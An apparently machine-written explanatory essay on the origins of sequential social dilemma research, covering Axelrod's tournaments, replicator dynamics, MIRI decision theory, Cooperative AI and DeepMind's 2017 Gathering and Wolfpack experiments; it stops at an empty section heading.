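# Where sequential social dilemma research came from, and how it became part of Cooperative AI

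## What a sequential social dilemma is and why its origin is disputed

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In a sequential social dilemma, this conflict plays out over many steps in a changing world, so cooperating or defecting (acting selfishly at the other's expense) is a learned pattern of behavior rather than a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, introduced the term in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), for which they trained software agents in two small video-game worlds called Gathering and Wolfpack. Since 2020, researchers have often presented such work as part of Cooperative AI, a field with ties to the AI safety community. That community, a loose network of people who study how advanced AI systems might do great harm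 and how to prevent it, already had its own theory of how rational agents can cooperate. There is more than one possible account of whether the DeepMind experiments drew on that theory and how they came to be called Cooperative AI.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, retells the usual story. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a deal for testifying against the other. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and testifying counts as defecting. The 2017 paper itself uses points instead of prison years. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

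Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters: $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation, $P$ the punishment for mutual defection, $S$ the "sucker" payoff of someone who cooperates with a defector, and $T$ the temptation payoff of the defector in that pairing. A game that consists of one such table of payoffs is a matrix game. Leibo and colleagues count a matrix game as a social dilemma when it satisfies four inequalities, a formulation they took from a 2002 paper by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache on learning in social dilemmas. The Prisoner's Dilemma passes all of them:

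1. $R > P$. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (3 > 1).
2. $R > S$. Mutual cooperation beats being the sucker (3 > 0).
3. $2R > T + S$. Mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (6 > 4). Players who alternated would average only 2 a round.
4. Either $T > R$, which is greed, or $P > S$, which is fear. Here both hold (4 > 3 and 1 > 0).

Greed and fear here are differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states explicitly that they imply nothing about what a player feels. The fourth condition requires only one of them, and two other standard games each have one without the other.

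| Game | $R$ | $P$ | $S$ | $T$ | Greed ($T - R$) | Fear ($P - S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, greed is the only motive to defect. A player gets 4 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, but does better to cooperate when facing a defector, getting 1 instead of 0.

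In Stag Hunt, the only motive to defect is fear. Defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating (3 rather than 4), but defecting against a defector earns more (1 rather than 0).

### From one move to many

The DeepMind agents learned by reinforcement learning. An agent of this kind acts, receives a number called a reward, and by trial and error adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward over the long run. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The setting in which several such agents meet is a Markov game, a game with states. At each step all the players act at once, and their joint actions, together with the current state, determine each player's reward and the next state, possibly with some chance involved. A player's payoff in the whole game is the reward it can expect to add up over time:

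$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. At the paper's default of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. A matrix game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state that both players can see in full.

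Leibo and colleagues extend the four inequalities to the larger setting by defining a sequential social dilemma as a triple $(\mathcal{M}, \Pi^C, \Pi^D)$: a Markov game $\mathcal{M}$, a set $\Pi^C$ of policies that count as cooperating, and a separate set $\Pi^D$ of policies that count as defecting. Pairing policies within and across the two sets gives four long-run payoffs, $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$, which form an empirical payoff matrix. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which these payoffs satisfy the inequalities.

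The researcher sorts policies by choosing a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, policies above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. Whether a Markov game is a sequential social dilemma therefore depends on how the researcher defines cooperation in it.

In a matrix game, cooperating is a single action. When cooperation takes many steps, an agent has to learn how to cooperate while it is still learning whether to. The paper's example is a narrow corridor, where cooperating may mean standing aside at the right moment to let a partner through. In other settings, the defector may need good timing to block a rival's way. Each player sees only part of the world, but may see enough of what the other is starting to do to respond partway through, and can cooperate to varying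 degrees. One of the two behaviours may also be much harder to learn than the other, and no adjustment of a matrix game's four payoffs can express that. Leibo and colleagues rely a good deal on this last point. They grant that realism is not a virtue in itself, and that Occam's razor would favour matrix games if sequential models led to the same conclusions.

### Decision theory and Cooperative AI

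AI-safety decision theory is work from the AI safety community on how an agent should choose when others can predict it, copy it or read its code. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues for the work on the grounds that people who build a smarter-than-human system need a theoretical account of good decisions, because tests cannot cover every situation the system will meet. A common test case is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. An agent that follows causal decision theory, the standard academic view, treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, and so does the copy. The rival proposals start from the observation that identical reasoning must produce identical moves, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and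 mutual defection. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009), the agent chooses a whole policy before it takes its observations into account, and it chooses as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) also represents the decision-maker as an abstract computation; Yudkowsky had already summarised the idea in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a reply to Dai. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) reduces the approach to one question for the agent: which output of this very decision function would have the best outcome? Related work studies program equilibrium, where the players are programs that can read one another's code. One paper on that subject, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), grew out of a research workshop that MIRI held in Berkeley in April 2013.

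Cooperative AI is the study of how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out the field's name and scope in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They included machines that cooperate with machines or with people, and tools that help people cooperate with each other. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes the field more narrowly, as the design of multi-agent systems whose results benefit the group. *What is Cooperative AI?*, course material from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports such research, centres on advanced AI and includes the risks that arise when such systems interact. The choice of definition affects how the 2017 experiments fit into the field's history. They used self-interested agents in shared worlds, so they easily fit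 the multi-agent definition, but under a definition built around the risks of advanced AI they look like early safety research.

### The order of events

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among language-model agents, traces one line of research from Robert Axelrod's 1980 computer tournaments, through early experiments with learning agents, to the DeepMind paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* adds two landmark books from the same period. These dates appear below alongside those of the decision-theory proposals.

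| Date | Event | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Axelrod publishes on his computer tournaments | Game theory and learning |
| 1982 | John Maynard Smith publishes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* | Game theory and learning |
| 1984 | Axelrod publishes *The Evolution of Cooperation* | Game theory and learning |
| 1994 | Michael Littman proposes Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning | Game theory and learning |
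| 1996 | Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites study reinforcement learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Game theory and learning |
| 2002 | Macy and Flache publish on learning in social dilemmas | Game theory and learning |
| 2009 | Dai proposes updateless decision theory | AI-safety decision theory |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky publishes timeless decision theory | AI-safety decision theory |
| February 2017 | DeepMind announces sequential social dilemmas | Game theory and learning |
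| October 2017 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish functional decision theory | AI-safety decision theory |
| August 2019 | Dafoe and colleagues write the first draft of their agenda | Cooperative AI |
| December 2020 | The agenda appears | Cooperative AI |

The functional decision theory paper came out eight months after DeepMind's announcement, and the 2020 agenda came out later still, so neither can have been a source for the announcement. Dai's and Yudkowsky's proposals came before it, so DeepMind could have borrowed from them, but the dates alone can't show that it did.

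### Two questions

Asking where this research came from can mean two things, which are easily confused. The first is where the 2017 research itself came from. The evidence for that is what the DeepMind team cited, which methods they used and what they said they were doing at the time. The second is who later began to describe such experiments as Cooperative AI, and why. The evidence for that is in documents from 2019 onwards and in the people and funding behind them.

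Answering one question does not settle the other. *CoopEval* includes Axelrod's tournaments in its background to Cooperative AI, but that does not mean Axelrod got the idea in 1980 from AI safety researchers. The same caution applies to the 2017 paper, although the case is less clear-cut because Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel co-wrote both that paper and the 2020 agenda. This overlap can lead a reader to interpret the earlier document in light of the later one without noticing the gap of nearly four years.

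There are three accounts of where sequential social dilemma research came from. The first, descent, is that DeepMind researchers took over ideas that AI safety researchers had worked out in decision theory. The second, relabelling, is that Cooperative AI put a new name on existing research. The third, parallel invention, is that the two groups arrived at similar ideas separately, starting from a common source such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Relabelling explains only the framing, so someone who accepts it still has to explain where the experiments came from.

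## The view that the research grew from evolutionary game theory and Axelrod's tournaments

Leibo and colleagues left a fairly clear record of their sources in their 2017 paper, which explains what some of them were for. Most of its citations on social dilemmas lead to work in multi-agent reinforcement learning or evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread or die out in a population according to the payoffs they earn. Researchers in both fields had studied how cooperation can arise among selfish players when no authority enforces it, a question that Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, made famous in the early 1980s. The case that sequential social dilemmas grew from this older research is strong, but some of the links are much better documented than others, and the direct link to Axelrod is among the weakest.

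### Axelrod's tournaments

Two players who meet only once in a Prisoner's Dilemma have no selfish reason to cooperate. In the iterated version they play many rounds, so each can reward or punish the other for earlier moves. Axelrod thought existing research gave players little help with the iterated game, and he held a computer tournament to find out how to play it well (*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1980).

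Academics from five disciplines sent in fourteen programs. Each program played 200 moves against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Each move earned both programs 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected, while a lone defector got 5. DeepMind later used the same payoffs, except that a lone defector got 4. Over 200 moves, two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. The winner was tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, which averaged 504 and was also the simplest entry. It cooperates on the first move and then repeats the opponent's previous move.

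In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) explained much of the result by a property he called niceness, which means never being the first to defect, at least until the last few moves. The eight nice entries took the top eight places, with average scores from 472 to 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 against one another, and there were enough of them that these games raised all their averages.

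The order among the nice programs depended largely on how they fared against an entry Axelrod calls DOWNING. This program kept running estimates of how often its opponent cooperated after DOWNING cooperated and after DOWNING defected, and then chose whatever would score highest in the long run. Its starting estimates implied that the opponent would not respond to its choices, so it defected on the first two moves. Tit for tat's replies shifted the estimates until DOWNING cooperated, but all but one of the other nice programs did badly against it. DOWNING came tenth, though Axelrod found that it would have won by a large margin if its starting estimates had implied a responsive opponent.

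Retaliation could also lower both players' scores. A program called JOSS played like tit for tat, except that it defected one time in ten after the opponent had cooperated. When the two met, JOSS's unprovoked defection on the sixth move started a long run of alternating retaliation. Another on move 25 left both programs defecting on every later move. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, when each would have scored 600 if both had always cooperated.

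Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported on a second tournament, with 62 entries from people who had all seen his analysis of the first. This time no one knew when a match would end, because each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which gave a match an even chance of ending by move 200. In practice the matches had five different lengths, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (2025). An unknown ending matters because players who know which move is last have an incentive to defect on it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting on the move before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. Axelrod (2000) called the prospect of further moves the "shadow of the future", and held that it gives even egoists a basis for cooperating.

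Tit for tat won again, and again only Rapoport had submitted it. Some entrants had learned from the first tournament to be more forgiving, and others to exploit forgiving opponents. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had shown that it would have won the first tournament, but in the second it came 24th. One reason was a program called TESTER, which settled into defecting every other move against any opponent that did not retaliate. TESTER gained little from this and came 46th. Tit for tat did well because it was nice, forgave quickly and retaliated at once.

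That does not make it the best strategy in general, and Axelrod argued that no strategy is best regardless of the opponents. *A new preprint* (2025), which announces the recent reproduction, describes a far larger tournament in which the best of Axelrod's second-round entries came only 16th. Almost all of the top fifteen strategies were trained with reinforcement-learning techniques.

### From a tournament to a population

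Axelrod next asked what would happen if successful programs became more common over a series of tournaments. He already had the scores of all 63 programs, including the random one, against one another, so he did not need to run new matches. He started the programs off in equal numbers and let each one's share of the next generation depend on its average score in the current generation. HARRINGTON, the only entry in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs. Those programs then died out, and by generation 1,000 HARRINGTON had died out too. Tit for tat was in the lead throughout.

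Axelrod called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because no mutations introduced new strategies. He also did not tie selection to genes. Unsuccessful strategies can become rarer because people keep what has worked for them, copy someone who is doing better, or lose their position after poor results. This broad view of selection makes the comparison with DeepMind's agents possible, since they learned rather than reproduced.

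Evolutionary game theorists have a standard equation for this kind of process, the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $f_i$ is that strategy's average payoff against the current population, and $\bar{f}$ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above average.

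Take a population that plays single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, with DeepMind's payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, and let $x$ be the share of cooperators. A cooperator gets 3 from another cooperator and nothing from a defector. A defector gets 4 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector. So:

$$f_C = 3x, \qquad f_D = 4x + (1-x) = 3x + 1$$

Defection earns exactly 1 more at every level of cooperation. The population average is $\bar{f} = x f_C + (1-x) f_D = 1 + 2x$, and the equation for cooperators becomes:

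$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(3x - 1 - 2x) = -x(1-x)$$

Cooperation therefore dies out from any starting point below 100 per cent. If 99 per cent of the population cooperate at first, that share falls to half after about 4.6 units of time and to 1 per cent after about 9.2. Over that period the average payoff falls from 2.98 to 1.02, even though the strategy with the higher payoff is always spreading.

Repetition changes this. Suppose each pair plays an iterated game with the same payoffs and the second tournament's chance of stopping, so a match lasts about 289 moves on average. If everyone either plays tit for tat or always defects, the expected scores for a whole match are roughly as follows.

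| Player | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 867 | 288 |
| Constant defector | 292 | 289 |

A defector gains from meeting tit for tat only on the first move. Tit for tat does better overall than defection once more than about one player in 576 uses it, and its share of the population then grows under the replicator equation.

In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton applied such reasoning to evolution in an article in *Science*. The Ford School's *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation* lists the properties of a strategy that they asked about: robustness, stability and initial viability. The calculation above is a case of initial viability, meaning whether a few cooperators can get a foothold among defectors. Stability is the reverse problem, whether a few defectors can break into a population that plays tit for tat. Let $w$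 be the chance that a match goes on for another move. A tit-for-tat player in such a population expects $R/(1-w)$ from a match, and a constant defector expects $T + wP/(1-w)$. The defector gains nothing if

$$w \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

which comes to one half with Axelrod's payoffs and one third with DeepMind's. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating is harder to keep out under Axelrod's payoffs, and $w$ must then be at least two thirds. Axelrod and Hamilton concluded that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable when future meetings are likely enough. That is a little too strong, since players who always cooperate score just as well among tit-for-tat players and can drift in by chance.

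Robert Trivers had already made the biological argument in a 1971 paper on reciprocal altruism. He proposed that natural selection can favour animals that help unrelated animals at some disadvantage to themselves, provided that the help tends to be mutual and cheats lose out on later help. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers outside DeepMind, also traces social dilemma research to the study of biological altruism.

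Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied what happens when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the pair fall into the same alternating retaliation that JOSS provoked. In simulations that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, tit for tat helped cooperation get started among defectors but then gave way to a more generous strategy that sometimes overlooks a defection. The following year they found that another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, could outperform tit for tat. A player using it repeats the last move after a good payoff ($R$ or $T$) and changes it after a bad one ($P$ or $S$). If one of two such players defects by accident, the victim receives $S$ and switches to defecting, while the offender receives $T$ and keeps defecting. Both then receive $P$, so both switch back to cooperating. The player needs to know only its own last move and payoff, so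 the strategy is close to a very simple form of reinforcement learning.

### How learning can follow the same equation

The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that, for one simple learning rule, the mathematics of evolutionary game theory also describes how an agent learns. This was not obvious, because evolutionary models describe strategies competing across a population, while a learning agent changes its own behaviour over time.

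Under this rule, due to the economist John Cross, an agent chooses action $i$ with probability $p_i$ and receives a payoff $u$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then moves $p_i$ upward by $\theta u(1-p_i)$, where $\theta$ is a small step size, and reduces the probability of every other action $j$ by $\theta u p_j$. A high payoff thus makes the action that produced it a good deal more likely. Writing $u_i$ for the expected payoff of action $i$ against the opponent's current behaviour, the average change in $p_i$ is:

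$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p_i] = \theta\Big[p_i u_i (1-p_i) - \sum_{j \ne i} p_j u_j p_i\Big] = \theta\, p_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the agent's own average payoff. This has the form of the replicator equation, with the probability of an action in the place of a strategy's share of a population. Börgers and Sarin showed that as the steps get smaller the randomness averages out, and the agent's path follows the equation over any fixed stretch of time. In the worked example, dividing DeepMind's payoffs by 4 puts them in the right range. The agent's probability of cooperating then falls in proportion to $x(1-x)/4$, whatever the other player does.

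Karl Tuyls, a Belgian computer scientist, did much to bring this result into multi-agent learning. From 2003 he and his colleagues derived a related equation for Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates the long-run reward from each action and corrects the estimate with experience. Their equation has a selection term like the replicator equation's and a mutation-like term that represents the agent's exploration. Tuyls was not an author of the 2017 paper, but he later worked at DeepMind and co-wrote follow-up studies. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of this research by Daan Bloembergen, Tuyls and two others as an example of the descriptive approach they take themselves, which is to study what happens when each agent uses a particular learning rule. They say that most earlier researchers working on Markov games had asked what each agent ought to do.

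But the theorem does not cover the DeepMind agents. They used Q-learning with neural networks in a world they could only partly see, and they usually took the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes explored by taking a random one. Even in simple matrix games, agents that explore this way need not follow the replicator equation. Michael Wunder, Michael Littman and Monica Babes found in 2010 that in some games resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, an idealised version of such learners could average a higher payoff than mutual defection gives. Leibo and colleagues say that researchers cannot apply the standard evolutionary and learning approaches to sequential social dilemmas, where equilibria take far more computation to find. Evolutionary game theory therefore gave them a way to think about their agents, but not the agents themselves.

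### Learning agents before 2017

Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953 under the name of stochastic games, and Littman proposed using them for multi-agent reinforcement learning in 1994. Littman's algorithm was for two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, which excludes social dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues use the Markov game framework but not Littman's algorithm.

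Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites applied Q-learning to the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in 1996. Their learners all found the best way to play against tit for tat. Pairs of learners had much more trouble, partly because each was changing while the other tried to adapt to it. Agents did best when they could look back over a longer history, kept their estimates in a lookup table rather than a neural network, and explored for longer. The DeepMind agents faced the same problem of adapting to an agent that was also learning. Leibo and colleagues used independent learners, which treat the other agent as part of the environment and do not reason about how it learns. They did not try to remove the resulting instability, on the grounds that real social environments have it too.

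The sociologists Macy and Flache used learning to model people. In their 2002 paper, they studied what happens in social dilemmas when players learn from what has worked instead of reasoning ahead. Each simulated player had an aspiration level, repeated actions with payoffs above it and tended to drop actions with payoffs below it. Two dissatisfied defectors could happen to cooperate at the same time, find the result satisfactory and keep cooperating. Macy and Flache called this stochastic collusion. It worked only for a narrow range of aspirations, because players with low aspirations settled for mutual defection and players with high ones were dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation. Leibo and colleagues took the four inequalities from this paper but not the learning rule.

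Enrique Munoz de Cote, Alessandro Lazaric and Marcello Restelli had a more practical aim in 2006. They modified Q-learning so that self-interested agents could learn to cooperate without leaving themselves open to exploitation. Their work concerns what an agent should do. Leibo and colleagues set such questions aside in their 2017 paper and mention this work only as part of a list.

A method from research on automated markets mattered more. In 2002 William Walsh and three colleagues wanted to compare bidding and pricing programs in games that were too complex to solve in full. They treated each program as a single move, estimated the payoffs by simulation and entered them in a table, which they could analyse with ordinary game theory. They also ran replicator dynamics on the table to see which equilibria a large population would be likely to reach. The general approach is known as empirical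 game-theoretic analysis, and Leibo and colleagues took the term "empirical payoff matrix" from Michael Wellman's 2006 paper on its methods.

Leibo and colleagues say that their formal definition of a sequential social dilemma builds on this method. An agent in Gathering can walk, turn, stand still or fire a beam, and none of these actions is cooperation or defection in itself. They therefore used trained policies as the strategies in the table, where Walsh's group had used bidding and pricing programs.

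### Whether the citations show a debt

Almost everyone who writes about cooperation cites Axelrod, and the 2017 paper's citations of him are largely a courtesy. Leibo and colleagues cite *The Evolution of Cooperation* in a list of works on direct reciprocity, alongside Trivers and Nowak and Sigmund, and a later paper of Axelrod's in a similar list on the enforcement of norms. Their experiments would have been the same without either list. But they also cite earlier work that they used, and one way to identify it is to ask what the paper would lose without it.

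| Earlier work | Use in the 2017 paper | What would be missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Macy and Flache | The four inequalities | The test for a social dilemma |
| Walsh and colleagues; Wellman | Empirical payoff matrices | The definition of a sequential social dilemma |
| Littman | Markov games as a setting for learning agents | The framework for the two games |
| Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues | Example of the descriptive approach | A precedent for studying what learners do |
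| Sandholm and Crites; Munoz de Cote and colleagues | Background list | Nothing specific |
| Axelrod; Trivers; Nowak and Sigmund | Background list | Nothing specific |

The row for Littman needs some caution because Leibo and colleagues define a Markov game without citing anyone, and cite Littman elsewhere, for learning methods. Other researchers had used the framework by then, so Leibo's team could have picked it up from almost anywhere in the field. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) cites both Shapley and Littman as foundations of multi-agent learning, and describes the 2017 work as extending the game-theoretic notion of a social dilemma to complex learned behaviour. This agrees with the definitions in the original paper but is weaker evidence than they are, because Leibo was describing his own work six years later.

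Axelrod's work resembles the 2017 paper in two ways. His table of tournament scores was much like an empirical payoff matrix, since each entry was an average from playing one whole program against another. He also required mutual cooperation to beat taking turns at exploitation, which is the third of the 2017 inequalities. These resemblances don't establish a larger role for Axelrod, because Leibo and colleagues credit other people in both cases and a resemblance doesn't show who learned from whom. The first work they cite is an essay on the Prisoner's Dilemma by Rapoport, who was writing about the game well before he sent tit for tat to Axelrod.

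Leibo and colleagues' main argument does depend on the wider tradition, though. They say that they address similar questions to the matrix-game models, such as the evolution of cooperation. They then argue that two games can both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma and still lead to opposite predictions about when cooperation will emerge. This result matters because researchers had spent decades using the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain cooperation, a practice that Axelrod did more than most to encourage.

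## What DeepMind's 2017 experiments did and found

Leibo and colleagues put two learning agents in a small world, changed features of the world or of the agents, and measured how selfishly the agents learned to behave. They wanted to describe what agents learn under different conditions, not to build cooperative ones, so if two agents learned to shoot at each other, that was a finding rather than a failure.

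### The definition in full

Take a cooperative policy $\pi^C$, a defecting policy $\pi^D$ and a state $s$ from which play begins. Let $V_1^{\pi,\pi'}(s)$ be the discounted reward that player 1 can expect from then on if player 1 follows $\pi$ and player 2 follows $\pi'$. The four payoffs of the empirical payoff matrix are:

$$R(s)=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C}(s), \qquad P(s)=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}(s)$$

$$S(s)=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D}(s), \qquad T(s)=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}(s)$$

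Player 2 must get the same payoffs when the roles are swapped. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which these payoffs satisfy the four inequalities.

It is hard to decide which policies count as cooperative and which as defecting. A player who can walk about and shoot might fire twice in an episode or two hundred times, and there is no natural point at which it stops being a cooperator. Leibo and colleagues say that this forces them to use thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy counts as cooperative below 5 shots per hundred steps and as defecting above 20. A policy that fires 10 shots belongs to neither set, but raising the lower threshold to 15 would make it cooperative. If enough such policies joined the cooperative set, $R$ could fall below $P$, and the same world would no longer count as a dilemma.

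Researchers still use this definition. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) repeats it almost unchanged in a study of dilemmas whose players face different rewards. The 2017 version excludes such dilemmas because it gives both players the same payoffs.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid, in episodes of 1,000 steps. At each step a player can move one square in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still or use a beam. It sees a small colour image covering 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side.

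In Gathering, players collect apples worth 1 point each. A collected apple grows back after $N_{\text{apple}}$ frames, so apples are scarcer when $N_{\text{apple}}$ is high. Players can also fire a beam in a straight line, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for $N_{\text{tagged}}$ frames. Hitting a rival earns no points, and its only benefit is that the shooter has the apples to itself while the rival is gone. Leibo and colleagues call $N_{\text{tagged}}$ the cost of conflict. The name is slightly confusing, because a longer removal hurts the victim more but also makes a hit more valuable to the shooter.

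"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" treats frequent firing as defecting and leaving the rival alone as cooperating. It measures aggressiveness as the number of shots divided by the time both players are in the game. A player on its own has nobody to shoot at, so including that time would make a successful attacker look less aggressive than it was.

In Wolfpack, two players are wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf gets $r_{\text{team}}$ if both are within a set distance of the prey, called the capture radius. A wolf that captures alone gets $r_{\text{lone}}$. In the game's story, the team reward reflects that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Here the measure of defection is 2 minus the average number of wolves per capture, which is 0 if the wolves always capture together and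 1 if they always capture alone.

Defecting therefore means attacking the other player in Gathering, but hunting without waiting for a partner in Wolfpack.

### How the agents learned

Each agent was a deep Q-network, a type of learner that DeepMind had already trained to play Atari video games. The network takes in the current image and puts out a value for each of the eight actions, which is an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. Suppose agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r_i$ and arrives in state $s'$. It then adjusts its estimate, with $\eta$ as a small step size:

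$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \eta\Big[r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\Big]$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the reward the agent has just received and the discounted value of its best next action. If their sum exceeds the old estimate, the estimate rises.

By default, the networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99. The agents began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten. Each agent stored its 100,000 most recent experiences and learned from them. The Gathering results come from agents trained for 40 million steps, equivalent to 40,000 full episodes.

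Leibo and colleagues describe their use of independent learners as a kind of bounded rationality. They did this to keep the learning problem manageable, and said researchers could in principle use agents that plan instead.

### From trained agents to a payoff matrix

To test whether Gathering was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues needed both cooperative and defecting policies. Their definition calls for thresholds to separate them, but in practice they sorted policies by training environment. They treated policies trained in worlds with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and those trained in worlds with scarce apples and long removals as defectors.

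They then drew one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player, played the policies against each other for an episode, and entered the rewards in the matching cells of a matrix. They repeated this with new draws until the average rewards stabilized, and produced one matrix for each combination of regrowth and removal times they tested.

The numbers in the following example are invented. They are for a single setting of Gathering, with every apple counted equally.

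| Player 1's policy | Player 2's policy | Apples in the first draw | Average after many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 52 and 48 | 50 each ($R$) |
| Cooperative | Defecting | 12 and 74 | 15 ($S$) and 70 ($T$) |
| Defecting | Cooperative | 66 and 18 | 70 ($T$) and 15 ($S$) |
| Defecting | Defecting | 33 and 27 | 30 each ($P$) |

Mutual cooperation gives each player more than mutual defection (50 > 30), being exploited (50 > 15), or taking turns exploiting each other (100 > 85 over two rounds). Greed, $T-R$, is 20 and fear, $P-S$, is 15. Both are positive, so this setting is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

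Now suppose the same policies play in a setting where apples grow back almost at once, and the averages are $R=90$, $S=80$, $T=85$ and $P=75$. Mutual cooperation is still the best outcome, but greed and fear are both −5, so the setting is not a social dilemma. Firing the beam wastes time that a player could spend collecting apples.

### What the agents learned to do

In Gathering, agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so where apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared quite early in training and mostly lasted. When aggression changed later, it almost always rose.

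Most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take every apple. The fear came from the risk of being peaceful against an aggressive player, because a peaceful player then never had time alone with the apples. Two aggressive players tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with them.

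The wolves hunted together more often when the team reward was larger and when the capture radius was wider. Sometimes they met first and then went after the prey together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other. Depending on the settings, the Wolfpack matrices included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts.

A third experiment kept to the same two games but changed the agents.

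| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on later rewards | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of past experience | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

The effect of later rewards seems to contradict Axelrod's view that the shadow of the future favours cooperation. In Gathering, the later reward comes from the attack itself. Suppose a player gives up one apple now to aim the beam and gains three extra apples fifty steps later (these numbers are also invented). At a discount factor of 0.99, the three later apples are worth about 1.8 apples now, which is more than the player gave up. At 0.95 they are worth only about 0.23, so the player does better not to attack.

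This is consistent with Axelrod's argument, which depends on players remembering what a partner did. DeepMind's agents chose each action from the current image alone. They could respond to an attack they could see but had no record of it once it left the screen, so they could not play anything like tit for tat over a whole episode.

Leibo and colleagues attribute the effect of a larger store to extra experience of the other player. They say this experience helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it in Gathering, and helps the wolves coordinate in Wolfpack.

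### Why a single matrix cannot show the effect of network size

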